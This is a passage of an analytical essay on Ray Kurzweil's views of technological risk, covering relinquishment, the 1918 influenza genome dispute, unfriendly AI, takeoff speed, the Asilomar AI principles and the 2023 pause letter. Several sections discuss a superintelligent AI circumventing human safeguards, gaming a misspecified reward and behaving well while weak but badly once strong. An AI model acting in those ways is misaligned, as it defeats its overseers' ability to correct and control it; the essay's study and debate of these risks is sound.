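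However, countries have given up weapons while keeping their defences against them. The United States continued its defensive research after it abandoned biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes. But researchers may have to make a small amount of a weapon to test a defence, and an inspector can't easily tell whether they are making it for defence or for use. Still, people need the defence only if somebody is going to build the weapon anyway. So this argument against relinquishment depends on the previous one, that a ban would fail and send the work underground.

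Kurzweil's moral argument is about the cost of delay. He asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques. His main example is golden rice, the vitamin-enriched crop that Joy also favoured. About half a million children a year were going blind for lack of vitamin A, and Kurzweil says that Greenpeace and other campaigners had delayed the rice by at least five years. (They can't have caused all of the delay. The first version contained little of the nutrient, and scientists published a much richer one only in 2005.)

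Delay does lead to deaths, and campaigners often give this too little weight. But those deaths have to be compared with the risk of extinction. About 55 million people died in 2005, out of a world population of 6.5 billion. Suppose, very generously, that new technology could have prevented all those deaths. A year's delay would then have led to the deaths of about 0.85 percent of the people alive, while extinction would have killed everyone. The delay would have reduced expected deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.85 percentage points, even without counting future generations. That is a small reduction, given that Kurzweil himself would say only that humanity's chances were better than even.

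He would answer that a delay would not lower the risk, because the dangerous work would continue underground. This may be true of some technologies, but he has to show it for each one, and he can't settle the question by pointing to the suffering of patients.

### The limits Kurzweil accepted

Kurzweil always accepted some limits. He told Congress that fine-grained relinquishment should be part of technologists' professional ethics, and in 2005 he counted ordinary safety regulation as essentially a form of it. This stretches the meaning of "relinquishment", since a company that has to test a drug before selling it hasn't relinquished anything.

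In nanotechnology, Kurzweil endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded with Christine Peterson. Under the guideline, engineers would agree not to build physical things that can replicate in a natural environment. Kurzweil wanted exceptions for the planetary immune system and for self-replicating probes to explore planets outside the solar system.

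The exception for the immune system is very large, because its defenders would replicate in the natural environment, which the guideline forbids. Kurzweil thought the exception would become necessary only once strong AI had merged with nanotechnology, so the ban would loosen when the machines became most powerful. People would then also need a way to decide who may use the exception, and he doesn't offer one.

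Kurzweil approved of the institute's other rules. Under them, designers should limit how far any replicating system can spread and make it traceable. Replicators should need some material that doesn't occur in nature. Whenever possible, only responsible parties who accept the guidelines should get the ability to manufacture at the molecular scale. His support for such a strict rule is surprising, because he credited the defeat of computer viruses to the free spread of knowledge.

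### The 1918 influenza genome

Kurzweil also agreed with Joy that scientists should not put the gene sequences of dangerous germs on the internet. In October 2005, just after the book came out, scientists announced in *Science* that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed some 50 million people. The full genome went into GenBank, a public online database. Within days KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported that he wanted the data taken down.

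In *A recipe for destruction*, published in the New York Times on 17 October, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the genome's publication "extremely foolish" and compared it to publishing precise designs for an atomic bomb. They thought the genome was worse in two ways. A bomb-maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone with the genome could modify an ordinary flu virus using the eight published genes. An atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, but a virus like this could kill tens of millions or more.

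They thought researchers could still publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help to explain why the virus was so deadly, without the complete sequence. Researchers could also share the sequence with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. The two men called for international agreements to limit the publication of such sequences and for a new Manhattan Project on defences against viruses. They conceded that un-publishing the genome was "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn".

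Supporters of publication replied, reasonably, that scientists around the world could use the sequence to detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil himself made the same argument about computer viruses when he wrote that restricting the knowledge would have slowed the response to each new attack. He can answer that a lethal virus is a special case, and that vetted researchers would still have the data under his proposal. I think that answer is sound, but by giving it he would concede that people can sometimes restrict dangerous knowledge without depriving defenders of what they need.

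The genome stayed online, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack. This doesn't prove that publication was safe, because twenty years could easily pass without an enormous disaster even if there was a small chance of one. Kurzweil reprinted the article in December 2020, during another pandemic, with a letter saying that the issue was as important as before.

### Temporary moratoriums

In his recommendations near the end of the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil writes that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" may be needed from time to time, and cites the pause in genetics. He adds that nanotechnology is unlikely to need one. He doesn't explain why, though he had noted earlier that the ethical debate about nanotechnology began a couple of decades before the dangerous applications.

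Kurzweil didn't like every moratorium. Transplant surgeons had agreed to stop putting certain animal organs into people because they feared that viruses from pigs or baboons would spread among humans as HIV had. He regretted that this could delay organs for patients who would die without them, and he mentioned a proposal by the ethicist Martine Rothblatt to replace the moratorium with guidelines and regulations.

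In 2005 Kurzweil accepted a temporary halt in principle, provided its supporters could say what would stop and kept it narrow, though he later declined to sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. In the 2005 passage on moratoriums, he doesn't say whether AI might ever need one. But a few paragraphs later, he writes that all the measures he has listed would be inadequate against dangerous strong AI.

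## What the 2005 book said about unfriendly AI

Kurzweil considered strong AI the greatest of the three dangers, but he wrote far less about it than about the other two. The chapter is more than thirty pages long and includes an estimated death toll for smallpox and a doubling time for nanobots. The passages on how to protect people from hostile AI total fewer than 600 words, most of them on pages 420 and 424. He wrote more than that about nanobots in the closing conversation alone.

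He was brief partly because he didn't think he had a solution. His safeguards for nanobots rely on the nanobots being stupid. Under the broadcast architecture, for example, a nanobot will never think of stealing the copying instructions from the server, but an intelligent machine might. In an earlier chapter, Kurzweil had written that people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled". He also expected any sufficiently intelligent system to find its own ways of acting on the physical world, even without a robot body.

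Kurzweil recommends making future machines more likely to share the values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity. He says the best way to do this is to foster those values in society now. He adds, "If this sounds vague, it is", and concedes that the strategy is not foolproof.

He supports it with three claims, which he returned to in his 2024 book: no purely technical strategy can work against hostile AI, AI will reflect human values because it will merge with people, and an open market is the best way to give AI those values. Bill Hibbard attacked all three in his October 2005 review, where he called the book good but said it failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI.

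### Whether people can restrain a greater intelligence

Kurzweil argued that technical safeguards designed by people would fail against a much cleverer machine, because it would find a flaw they had missed. In his words, "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent" the measures of a lesser one.

"Always" is too strong, because guards with walls and weapons can hold a prisoner who is much cleverer than they are. But the gap in intelligence between a prisoner and a guard is tiny compared with the one Kurzweil expected between people and machines by the 2040s, and mice could not build a cage that would hold a person. The machine would also need to find only one flaw that its designers had missed. He was probably right that people shouldn't stake their survival on confining it.

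Hibbard replied that this matters only if the machine wants to get out, and proposed designing the greater intelligence "to not want to circumvent protective measures". Most parents could easily take their children's food, but the children are protected because their parents don't want to. If engineers got the machine's goals right, its intelligence would help maintain the safeguards. Hibbard expected some people to build machines with worse goals, and wanted his law-abiding AIs to deal with those. He thought all this would be very difficult but necessary, much as Kurzweil thought about defences against nanobots.

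Kurzweil could answer that getting the goals right is the hard part. If engineers rewarded a medical AI for keeping people out of hospital, it might prevent illness, or it might find ways to have sick people turned away. A cleverer machine would find more such loopholes, so the original problem would return when engineers specified the goals. In *Ray Kurzweil* (2009), an interview with h+, a magazine about human enhancement, he said that nobody could make AIs safe by adding a small subroutine, and that safety depended on the AI's "goals and intentions". He partly conceded Hibbard's point here, since Hibbard wanted engineers to work on goals.

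Kurzweil credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with extensive analysis of how an AI might remain friendly to people once it can modify its own design. He reports, and doesn't dispute, Yudkowsky's warning that nobody could recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must "get it right the first time". According to a note, Yudkowsky had formed the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work out how to make AI benevolent before machines came close to human ability. Kurzweil concludes that such proposals are useful for discussion, but that nobody could yet devise a strategy to "absolutely ensure" that future AI would have human values.

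Complete assurance is an unfair standard for a defence against unfriendly AI. Kurzweil admitted that no available strategy could give it against nanobots either, and he still wanted people to invest in defences. His own plan of fostering good values in society doesn't provide it. Somebody would still have to get those values into the machine, which is at least partly a technical job, and a tolerant society could build an intolerant AI by mistake.

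The claim is easier to defend if one stresses "purely", so that it means engineering is necessary but not enough. Kurzweil may have meant this, because in one sentence of his recommendations he calls for more support for defensive work on AI as strong AI gets closer. But he doesn't say what that work would consist of.

### Whether AI will be "us"

Kurzweil expected AI to acquire human values mainly by merging with people. He wrote that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He thought nanobots would connect people's brains to machine intelligence, so AI would develop inside people who already had those values.

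Kurzweil uses "us" in two senses. In one, any machine intelligence that human civilization produces counts as human, wherever it runs. This doesn't make people any safer, because an AI that killed everyone would also count as human. The argument therefore has to rest on the other sense, in which brains and machines are physically joined.

Merging with machines would give people some influence over AI at first, but their biological share would shrink quickly. Kurzweil thought the power of the biological brain was more or less fixed, while the machine part would at least double every year once established. If the two parts start equal, then after ten years the machine part is at least 1,024 times as powerful, and the biological part supplies less than 0.1 percent of the total. A person's values might survive this, as some childhood values survive into adult life, but Kurzweil gives no reason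 why they must. He expected a "postbiological era" eventually, and wrote only that one could hope human values would remain influential.

The order of events matters here, as it does for the defences. Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would arrive a few years before strong AI, so people would already have some machine intelligence in their heads when strong AI did. If strong AI came first, it would for a while be a machine with no human part, and people would have to rely on the technical safeguards that he thought couldn't work.

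Hibbard objected to the word "us". He thought it would mean the wealthy and powerful at first, "and the rest of us later if they allow it". He expected unregulated AI to intensify military and economic competition. People would keep their competitive instincts while the gaps in intelligence between them grew wider than the present gap between people and their pets. They would then respect one another according to intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's principle of respect for human consciousness. Hibbard wanted the public to hear about this prospect in time to decide whether they wanted it. He also pointed out that one could use Kurzweil's argument to oppose regulating nuclear weapons, since "we" build and control those too.

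Kurzweil has a fairly good reply about wealth in his next chapter. New information technology is expensive while it works badly, and by the time it works well almost everyone can afford it. His examples are mobile phones and AIDS drugs, which had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars a year per patient to around a hundred in poor countries. In 2005 the rich were about ten years ahead of everyone else, and he expected this lead to shrink to two or three years by 2025. If machine intelligence doubles annually, cutting the lead from ten years to three would reduce the advantage from a thousandfold to eightfold, which people could perhaps live with for a while.

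But the owner of an early mobile phone couldn't use it to stop other people from buying one. People eight times as intelligent as everyone else might well be able to protect their lead, which is the point of Hibbard's "if they allow it".

Equal access wouldn't solve the problem of bad values either. The people who merge with AI would include some of the terrorists Kurzweil feared, whose values are also human. He admits near the end of the chapter that there is an "apparent lack of consensus" about what human values should be.

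### The case for an open market

Kurzweil thought the best way to make technology reflect widely shared values was an open market, where progress comes in small steps and each step needs "market acceptance". He called the argument subtle and didn't spell it out. Presumably he meant that companies would offer AI products, customers would reject those that behaved badly, and the designs that survived many rounds of this would suit a great many people. The alternative he had in mind was secret government programmes. He objected that under these, as under relinquishment, dangerous work would continue underground.

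This argument has some merit. A single secret programme might produce one very powerful AI with the values of a few officials. A market would probably produce many AIs with different owners, so no single owner could overrule all the rest. Companies also have a strong reason to make products that do what customers want.

However, customers mostly reject products whose faults they notice and suffer from themselves. An army may be satisfied with an AI weapon, but the people it is used against have no say in whether the army buys it. A more worrying case is a machine that behaves well while it is weak and badly once it is strong. Customers would have no reason to reject it until it was too strong for them to do so. Kurzweil reports Yudkowsky's warning that strong AI can't be recalled, but in the next paragraph he recommends a method that depends on customers being able to reject what they don't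 like.

Hibbard thought Kurzweil could not possibly have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons to the secret government programmes that controlled them. He also took Kurzweil and Joy's article on the 1918 influenza genome as evidence that they preferred secret government programmes for viruses. This slightly exaggerates their position, because they would have given vetted researchers outside government access to the sequence. But they chose the Manhattan Project as their model, and it was a highly secret government programme.

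Hibbard wanted rules for AI that citizens had agreed on collectively, as democracies have for other dangerous technologies, and some effort to extend those rules internationally. Kurzweil could reply that AI is much harder to restrict than an atomic bomb. He expected it to come out of many separate projects, nearly all with peaceful uses, so no government could keep it to itself. This is a good argument against a secret monopoly, which Hibbard wasn't proposing. Companies already sell aircraft and medicines in a competitive market under strict safety rules. Kurzweil accepted ordinary safety regulation elsewhere in the chapter but doesn't explain why AI should be different.

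Hibbard also noticed that when Kurzweil replies to his critics on regulation, he considers only whether it would slow technology down. Kurzweil answers that regulation has had no measurable effect on the trends in the book. If that is right, regulating AI would slow progress little, which removes one of the main reasons for avoiding it.

### Gradual and sudden takeoff

The market argument works only if AI improves in small steps. Yudkowsky expected it to improve very suddenly at some point. In a short essay for MIRI in September 2007, he explained how his view differed from Kurzweil's. He divided believers in the Singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

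| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after such minds exist | Vinge |
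| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | The process runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. Someone who forecasts 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that progress will keep the pace it had when human brains did the research. Yudkowsky expected a much faster pace once machines did the research, because transistors are much faster than neurons.

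Yudkowsky was annoyed that people kept mixing the schools together. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that their 2008 conversation went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's own institute was not always careful about the distinction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, cites Kurzweil's 2005 book for a later name for the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965.

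Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement in intelligence makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit, and the fiftieth round after the first produces about 117 improvements. How sudden the explosion would be also depends on the length of each round. Fifty rounds take fifty years if each lasts a year, but about seven weeks if each lasts a day. The strong claim therefore needs short rounds as well as a *k* above one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the returns on this kind of self-improvement as an open problem.

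Researchers now discuss this as "takeoff speed". A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes how quickly things change after advanced AI arrives from the question of when it will arrive. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. A "hard" takeoff is much faster.

Takeoff speed determines how many mistakes people can make and still recover from. If takeoff is slow, they will see what is happening before the situation becomes desperate. They can test AIs slightly below human level, involve governments and fix what goes wrong, so they don't need to get everything right in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes this case, but warns that a slow takeoff would also be muddled and hard to control. If takeoff lasts only days, people will have to rely on whatever they built into the AI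 beforehand.

Kurzweil had answered the idea of a sudden takeoff in an earlier chapter of the 2005 book. He accepted the logic of runaway self-improvement and said his own view was "only slightly different", in its timing. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall wouldn't get very far in improving human intelligence, even with the brain's design in front of them, though a hundred scientists and engineers with the right training might. He thought a machine that had just passed the Turing test would be more like the shoppers. He therefore expected a period of consolidation after 2029, with the enormous expansion of intelligence coming only in the mid-2040s. In the 2009 interview he again said that researchers would reach their goal by "thousands of little steps", with no grand leap.

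This is a reasonable answer, but machines may not acquire skills in the same order as people. Kurzweil expected them to match the best humans in one field after another. A machine could become excellent at AI research while still poor at small talk, and so be a useful engineer before it passed the Turing test. He also said that one strong AI would immediately lead to many, so going from one artificial engineer to a hundred might take very little time.

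Even a takeoff that lasts sixteen years could end suddenly, because Kurzweil expected the cycles of self-improvement to get shorter. As a hypothetical example, if the first cycle started in 2029 and took eight years, and each later cycle took half as long as the one before, the machines would complete four cycles by 2044. All the remaining cycles, however many physics allowed, would happen within the next year. People would have almost no time to correct errors that appeared only in the most capable machines, even though they would have had plenty of time to correct those that showed up in the early ones.

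## From the Singularity Institute to the Asilomar principles, 2006 to 2022

Kurzweil disagreed with Yudkowsky about takeoff but still worked with Yudkowsky's institute. In the years after the 2005 book, he joined the institute's board, co-founded a school for executives and went to work for Google. He also publicly defended his view of AI's dangers several times, and in 2017 he signed the Asilomar principles, which seem to commit him to more restraint than he usually favoured.

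### The institute, the school and Google

Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003, according to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky had realized that such an AI might not share humane values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

In 2006 the Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day conference at Stanford. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as co-founders. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and his website co-sponsored the event. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed two questions for Kurzweil: whether takeoff would be soft or hard, and "how will humans stay in control?" Bill McKibben, who wanted much less technology, took part from Maine by life-size 3D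 video. Kurzweil appeared at every summit up to 2012. Judging by their titles, his later talks were mostly about exponential growth and how to build a mind.

He also became a director of the institute, and a blog, The Praxis Effect, still listed him as one in October 2010. Kurzweil was a slightly odd recruit to its work on safe goals, since he had just written that no purely technical strategy could work. But the institute did not campaign for a halt in those years, so he could support its research without accepting any limit on AI. The institute, now called MIRI, now holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem.

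Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University in 2008, according to Fortune (2017). Gelles (2009) reported in the Financial Times that Google and NASA were backing it. Its mission statement was to teach leaders in business, science, finance and government to use fast-improving technologies on "humanity's grand challenges", and did not mention danger. In December 2012 the school bought the Singularity Summit and the Singularity Institute's name. Singularity University (2012) announced that the institute would spend the money on technical research and change its name. A school that promoted the technology was helping to pay for research into its risks. This fits Kurzweil's general outlook, in which industry goes ahead while specialists work on safety, but it leaves open what should happen if the specialists fall behind.

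Eight days later Kurzweil announced that he was joining Google. *Ray Kurzweil joins Google as Director of Engineering* (Press and Appearances, 2012) quotes him as planning to work on machine learning and language, and his team later built the feature that suggests short replies to emails. In 2018 Google published its own AI principles, promising not to build AI weapons (a promise it dropped in 2025) and to proceed where there was a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This is close to Kurzweil's own test, with Google judging the benefits and risks. Joining Google gave Kurzweil an employer with a great deal of money at stake in AI, but he had already held the same opinions for years.

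### "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence"

In late 2014, Elon Musk suggested that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (quoted in Business Insider's *KURZWEIL*). The physicist Stephen Hawking feared that a full AI would redesign itself and "could spell the end of the human race" (reported by Thought Leader, a South African blog site). Kurzweil answered them in a short essay, "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", which TIME published on 19 December.

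He did not deny the danger. He wrote that if AI became an existential threat it would not be the first, because he had grown up with nuclear drills at school and the threat of engineered viruses had come later. His case for calm went roughly as follows:

1. Films show one or two groups fighting over "the AI", or the AI fighting everybody. In reality a billion or two people already had AI in their hands, through their phones.
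2. Groups of people would still come into conflict, each with AI to help them. But rates of violent death had fallen for centuries, as the psychologist Steven Pinker documents.
3. Biologists had kept genetic engineering safe with guidelines, and AI researchers could do the same. Human-level AI was at least fifteen years away, so they had time.
4. AI would help to cure diseases and clean up the environment. People therefore had a "moral imperative" to pursue it while controlling the peril.

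Kurzweil suggested guidelines under which developers would clearly define each AI program's mission and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use. He thought improving human government and social institutions mattered even more.

Most of this concerns people who misuse AI, whereas Hawking warned about a machine that would "take off on its own". Encryption can keep a thief from running a program, but it does nothing if the program itself has bad goals. The decline in violence among humans also had causes that may not apply to a machine.

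### The comparison with biotechnology

Kurzweil again cited the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar as a precedent. In the essay he wrote that there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. By 2017 he said that the number of people harmed by the abuse of biotechnology, "either accidentally or intentionally", was zero. That slightly overstates a record that is still impressive, since his own 2005 book mentions a death in a gene-therapy trial, though he could argue that a failed treatment isn't abuse. He also noted that the biologists' first guidelines were vague, and that scientists made them stricter over time until many became law.

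Bacteria, like his nanobots, are not intelligent enough to look for a flaw in the safeguards. Kurzweil accepts that AI is different. In the same 2017 talk he said that technical strategies exist for biotechnology and nanotechnology, but that "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable". If so, the biologists' success is poor evidence that guidelines will restrain a superhuman AI.

Revising rules over decades is also a kind of trial and error, which Kurzweil had ruled out for existential risks. The Fiscal Times' *2029*, a report on his forecast, ends with Nick Bostrom's warning that "We will only get one chance." Kurzweil's comparison is therefore quite good for AI weak enough for people to correct, but gets worse as AI becomes more capable.

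The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a more practical difficulty in an interview about AI ethics (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). Doctors and architects need training and a licence, so their professions can enforce a code of ethics, but anyone who can write software is effectively a programmer. This has become less of a problem for the most powerful systems, because they need so much computing power that only a few companies can build them, and rules would only have to bind those companies.

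### The claim that AI is in many hands

The small number of companies is a problem for Kurzweil's other argument, that AI is safer because billions of people have it. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, he said there were three billion smartphones and that Google had released its AI algorithms to everyone as TensorFlow, a free software kit for building AI systems. He thought no tyrant or single machine could dominate a world in which everybody has AI to help them.

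But using an AI does not give people control over it. The company that trains the system decides what it will do, and can change it or switch it off. TensorFlow gives a phone owner the tools but not the data or the computers. At a conference in January 2017, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked whether AI tended towards "winner take all", since whoever is ahead can pull further ahead. Bostrom spoke there of huge first-mover advantages, according to the rough transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*.

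Kurzweil could reply that several companies compete and that their prices keep falling. Such competition gives the public some protection as long as no company gets far ahead. If machines began to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might end the competition.

If many people do have access to AI, that creates another danger. If two billion people have an AI that could help design a deadly virus, and one in a million wants to design one, there are 2,000 would-be attackers. Kurzweil recognized this danger in 2005, when he and Joy objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza genome, but in the TIME essay he treats wide access only as a safeguard.

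### The Council on Foreign Relations talk

Kurzweil spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, in late 2017. *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics* is Thompson's (2017) edited version of the conversation for Wired, and the Council's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society* is the fuller transcript.

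Kurzweil said that he was at first delighted that these technologies might end poverty and disease, then alarmed that they might destroy humanity, and finally convinced that people had a moral duty to keep developing them while attending to the danger. He said that banning or slowing AI was "really not the right approach" and that people should guide it instead. When Thompson asked what rules Congress might make, Kurzweil favoured open-source software and data, and admitted that it was "not clear what the right answers are".

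Kurzweil was gloomier than the title of his TIME essay suggests. He expected humanity to survive but was less optimistic about avoiding "difficult episodes", and gave the 50 million deaths of the Second World War as an example.

Kurzweil also had doubts about a proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He thought the ban sounded like a good idea, but argued that drones, unlike smallpox, have uses people want to keep, and that the same drone that takes medicine to a hospital could carry a bomb. But governments can ban one use of a technology without banning the technology itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chlorine as a weapon but allows its use in purifying drinking water.

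The last questioner, Jaime Yassif of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what technologists should do to reduce existential risks. Kurzweil replied that if something more powerful than people wanted to destroy them, the best strategy was "not to get in that situation in the first place". Failing that, he said, people should get a still more intelligent AI on their side. He also repeated his 2005 advice to foster good values in society, and again called it "not foolproof".

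This answer weakens Kurzweil's case. As he had conceded in 2005, a smarter AI can protect people only if it is on their side, so asking it for help doesn't solve the original problem. The most obvious way to avoid the situation is to wait to build such a machine until somebody knows how to give it good goals. Kurzweil didn't discuss this option, although he had dismissed slowing down earlier in the talk.

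### The Asilomar AI principles

Kurzweil told the Council that AI researchers had held their own Asilomar conference that January and had agreed on a set of ethics "which we all signed off on". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, organized the conference. Its staff drafted principles from existing reports and revised them after surveying attendees in advance. Small groups at the conference proposed changes, and everyone then voted on each version. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that at least 90 percent of participants supported each of the final 23 principles. GeekWire names Kurzweil among the early signers, along with Hawking and Musk, whom he had answered in TIME.

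He also sat on a panel there about superintelligence. He said that technologists should do all they could to make AI safe, but that technology alone could not solve the problem, because a perfectly safe AI might still serve a totalitarian government. This point holds whether or not people merge with machines. According to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), he suggested that a slow takeoff might be better. Others on the panel discussed how to get one. Bostrom wanted whoever led the field to be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the critical point. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, thought the leading developers might agree to spend some years verifying their systems.

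The 23 principles include no call for a halt, but several imply restraint. The wording below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Principle | Wording | What a signer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Giving up some speed when racing makes developers careless |
| 10, Value Alignment | Designers must ensure that goals and behaviours "can be assured to align with human values" | Not building highly autonomous systems without that assurance |
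| 18, AI Arms Race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" | Restraint by governments in developing these weapons |
| 21, Risks | "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" | Costlier precautions against larger risks |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | "strict safety and control measures" | Not running dangerous self-improving systems without such controls |

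Despite its title, the arms-race principle covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and races between companies come under principle 5 (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Kurzweil could sign the arms-race principle and still doubt that a ban would work, but he would then need another way to prevent the race, and he didn't offer one to the Council.

The principle on catastrophic risks could be very demanding. The expected impact of a risk is usually its probability multiplied by the harm. With 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 75 million expected deaths, more than Kurzweil's figure for the Second World War. Lin objected that very large harms can "break the math" even when their probability is tiny, and gave 0.000001 percent as an example. At that probability, only 75 of the people now living would be expected to die, so the problem arises mainly for those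 who also count future generations. Kurzweil never claimed that the risk was tiny. By signing, he accepted the need for major precautions, which would have to include delay if nothing less drastic was enough.

Principles 10 and 22 are harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's other views. He endorsed Principle 22, which demands strict control of self-improving AI, and later that year called intelligence inherently uncontrollable. Principle 10 requires designers to ensure that AI follows human values, which in 2005 he thought nobody could yet guarantee. If his claims and the principles are both right, developers must not build such systems until they learn how to meet these conditions.

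The wording leaves Kurzweil some latitude. "Assured" might mean reasonable confidence rather than certainty, and "control measures" might apply to the people in the laboratory, through inspections and limits on access. But even on these readings, a developer who has not yet met the conditions has to wait. Signing therefore commits a person to conditional restraint, though a signatory can still reject a halt at a particular time if the conditions have been met or the systems are not yet dangerous. Kurzweil had already accepted targeted temporary moratoriums in 2005, so this should not have been a large step for him.

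Kurzweil told the Council that many of the principles were "somewhat vague", and expected them to become stricter, as the biologists' guidelines had. Until then, the principles do not specify who decides whether the controls are strict enough, so in practice the company building a self-improving system would judge its own safeguards. Bill Hibbard objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that without openness about AI, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably.

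## The refusal to sign the 2023 pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated eight days later, six years after the Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil did not sign the letter, usually called the pause letter, and explained why in a statement of about 150 words.

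The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) starts from a principle Kurzweil had endorsed in 2017, that people should plan for advanced AI as carefully as its importance warrants. The signers thought this wasn't happening. They described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They argued that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that more powerful systems require more confidence. OpenAI had written that the leading developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and the signers said that point had arrived.

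The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outsiders would audit the rules. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI, but they did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4.

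By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. Kurzweil thought it asked for the wrong thing. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, gives four reasons:

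1. The criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" is "too vague to be practical".
2. Those who pause may fall far behind companies or countries that don't.
3. AI has "tremendous benefits" in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields.
4. People can deal with the signers' safety concerns "in a more tailored way" that spares this research.

Kurzweil added that he had helped write the Asilomar principles, so he knew that safety was a critical issue. Singularity Group (2023), the successor to Singularity University, issued the same text as a press release on 9 May. He was still working for Google, one of the few companies the pause would have applied to.

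### Whether the criterion was too vague

Kurzweil was right that the letter's wording was vague. "More powerful" could refer to a system's size, its test scores or the range of things it can do. Developers also can't be sure how capable a system will be until they have trained it, so a company could not have known whether a planned training run would break the rule.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published on 31 March, answers this by suggesting measuring the total computation that goes into a training run and pausing runs above some threshold. A company knows this total before it starts, because it depends on how many chips the company uses and for how long. The institute did not name a threshold, and it would have struggled to base one on GPT-4, since OpenAI kept the model's training computation secret. The research group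 Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 25,000 chips about 93 days if each did 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

Governments soon put numbers like this into their rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

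| Model or rule | Training operations | Compared with the GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), estimate | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | One sixth |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Half |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | Equal |
| US executive order (2023) and California law (2025) | 10²⁶ | Five times |

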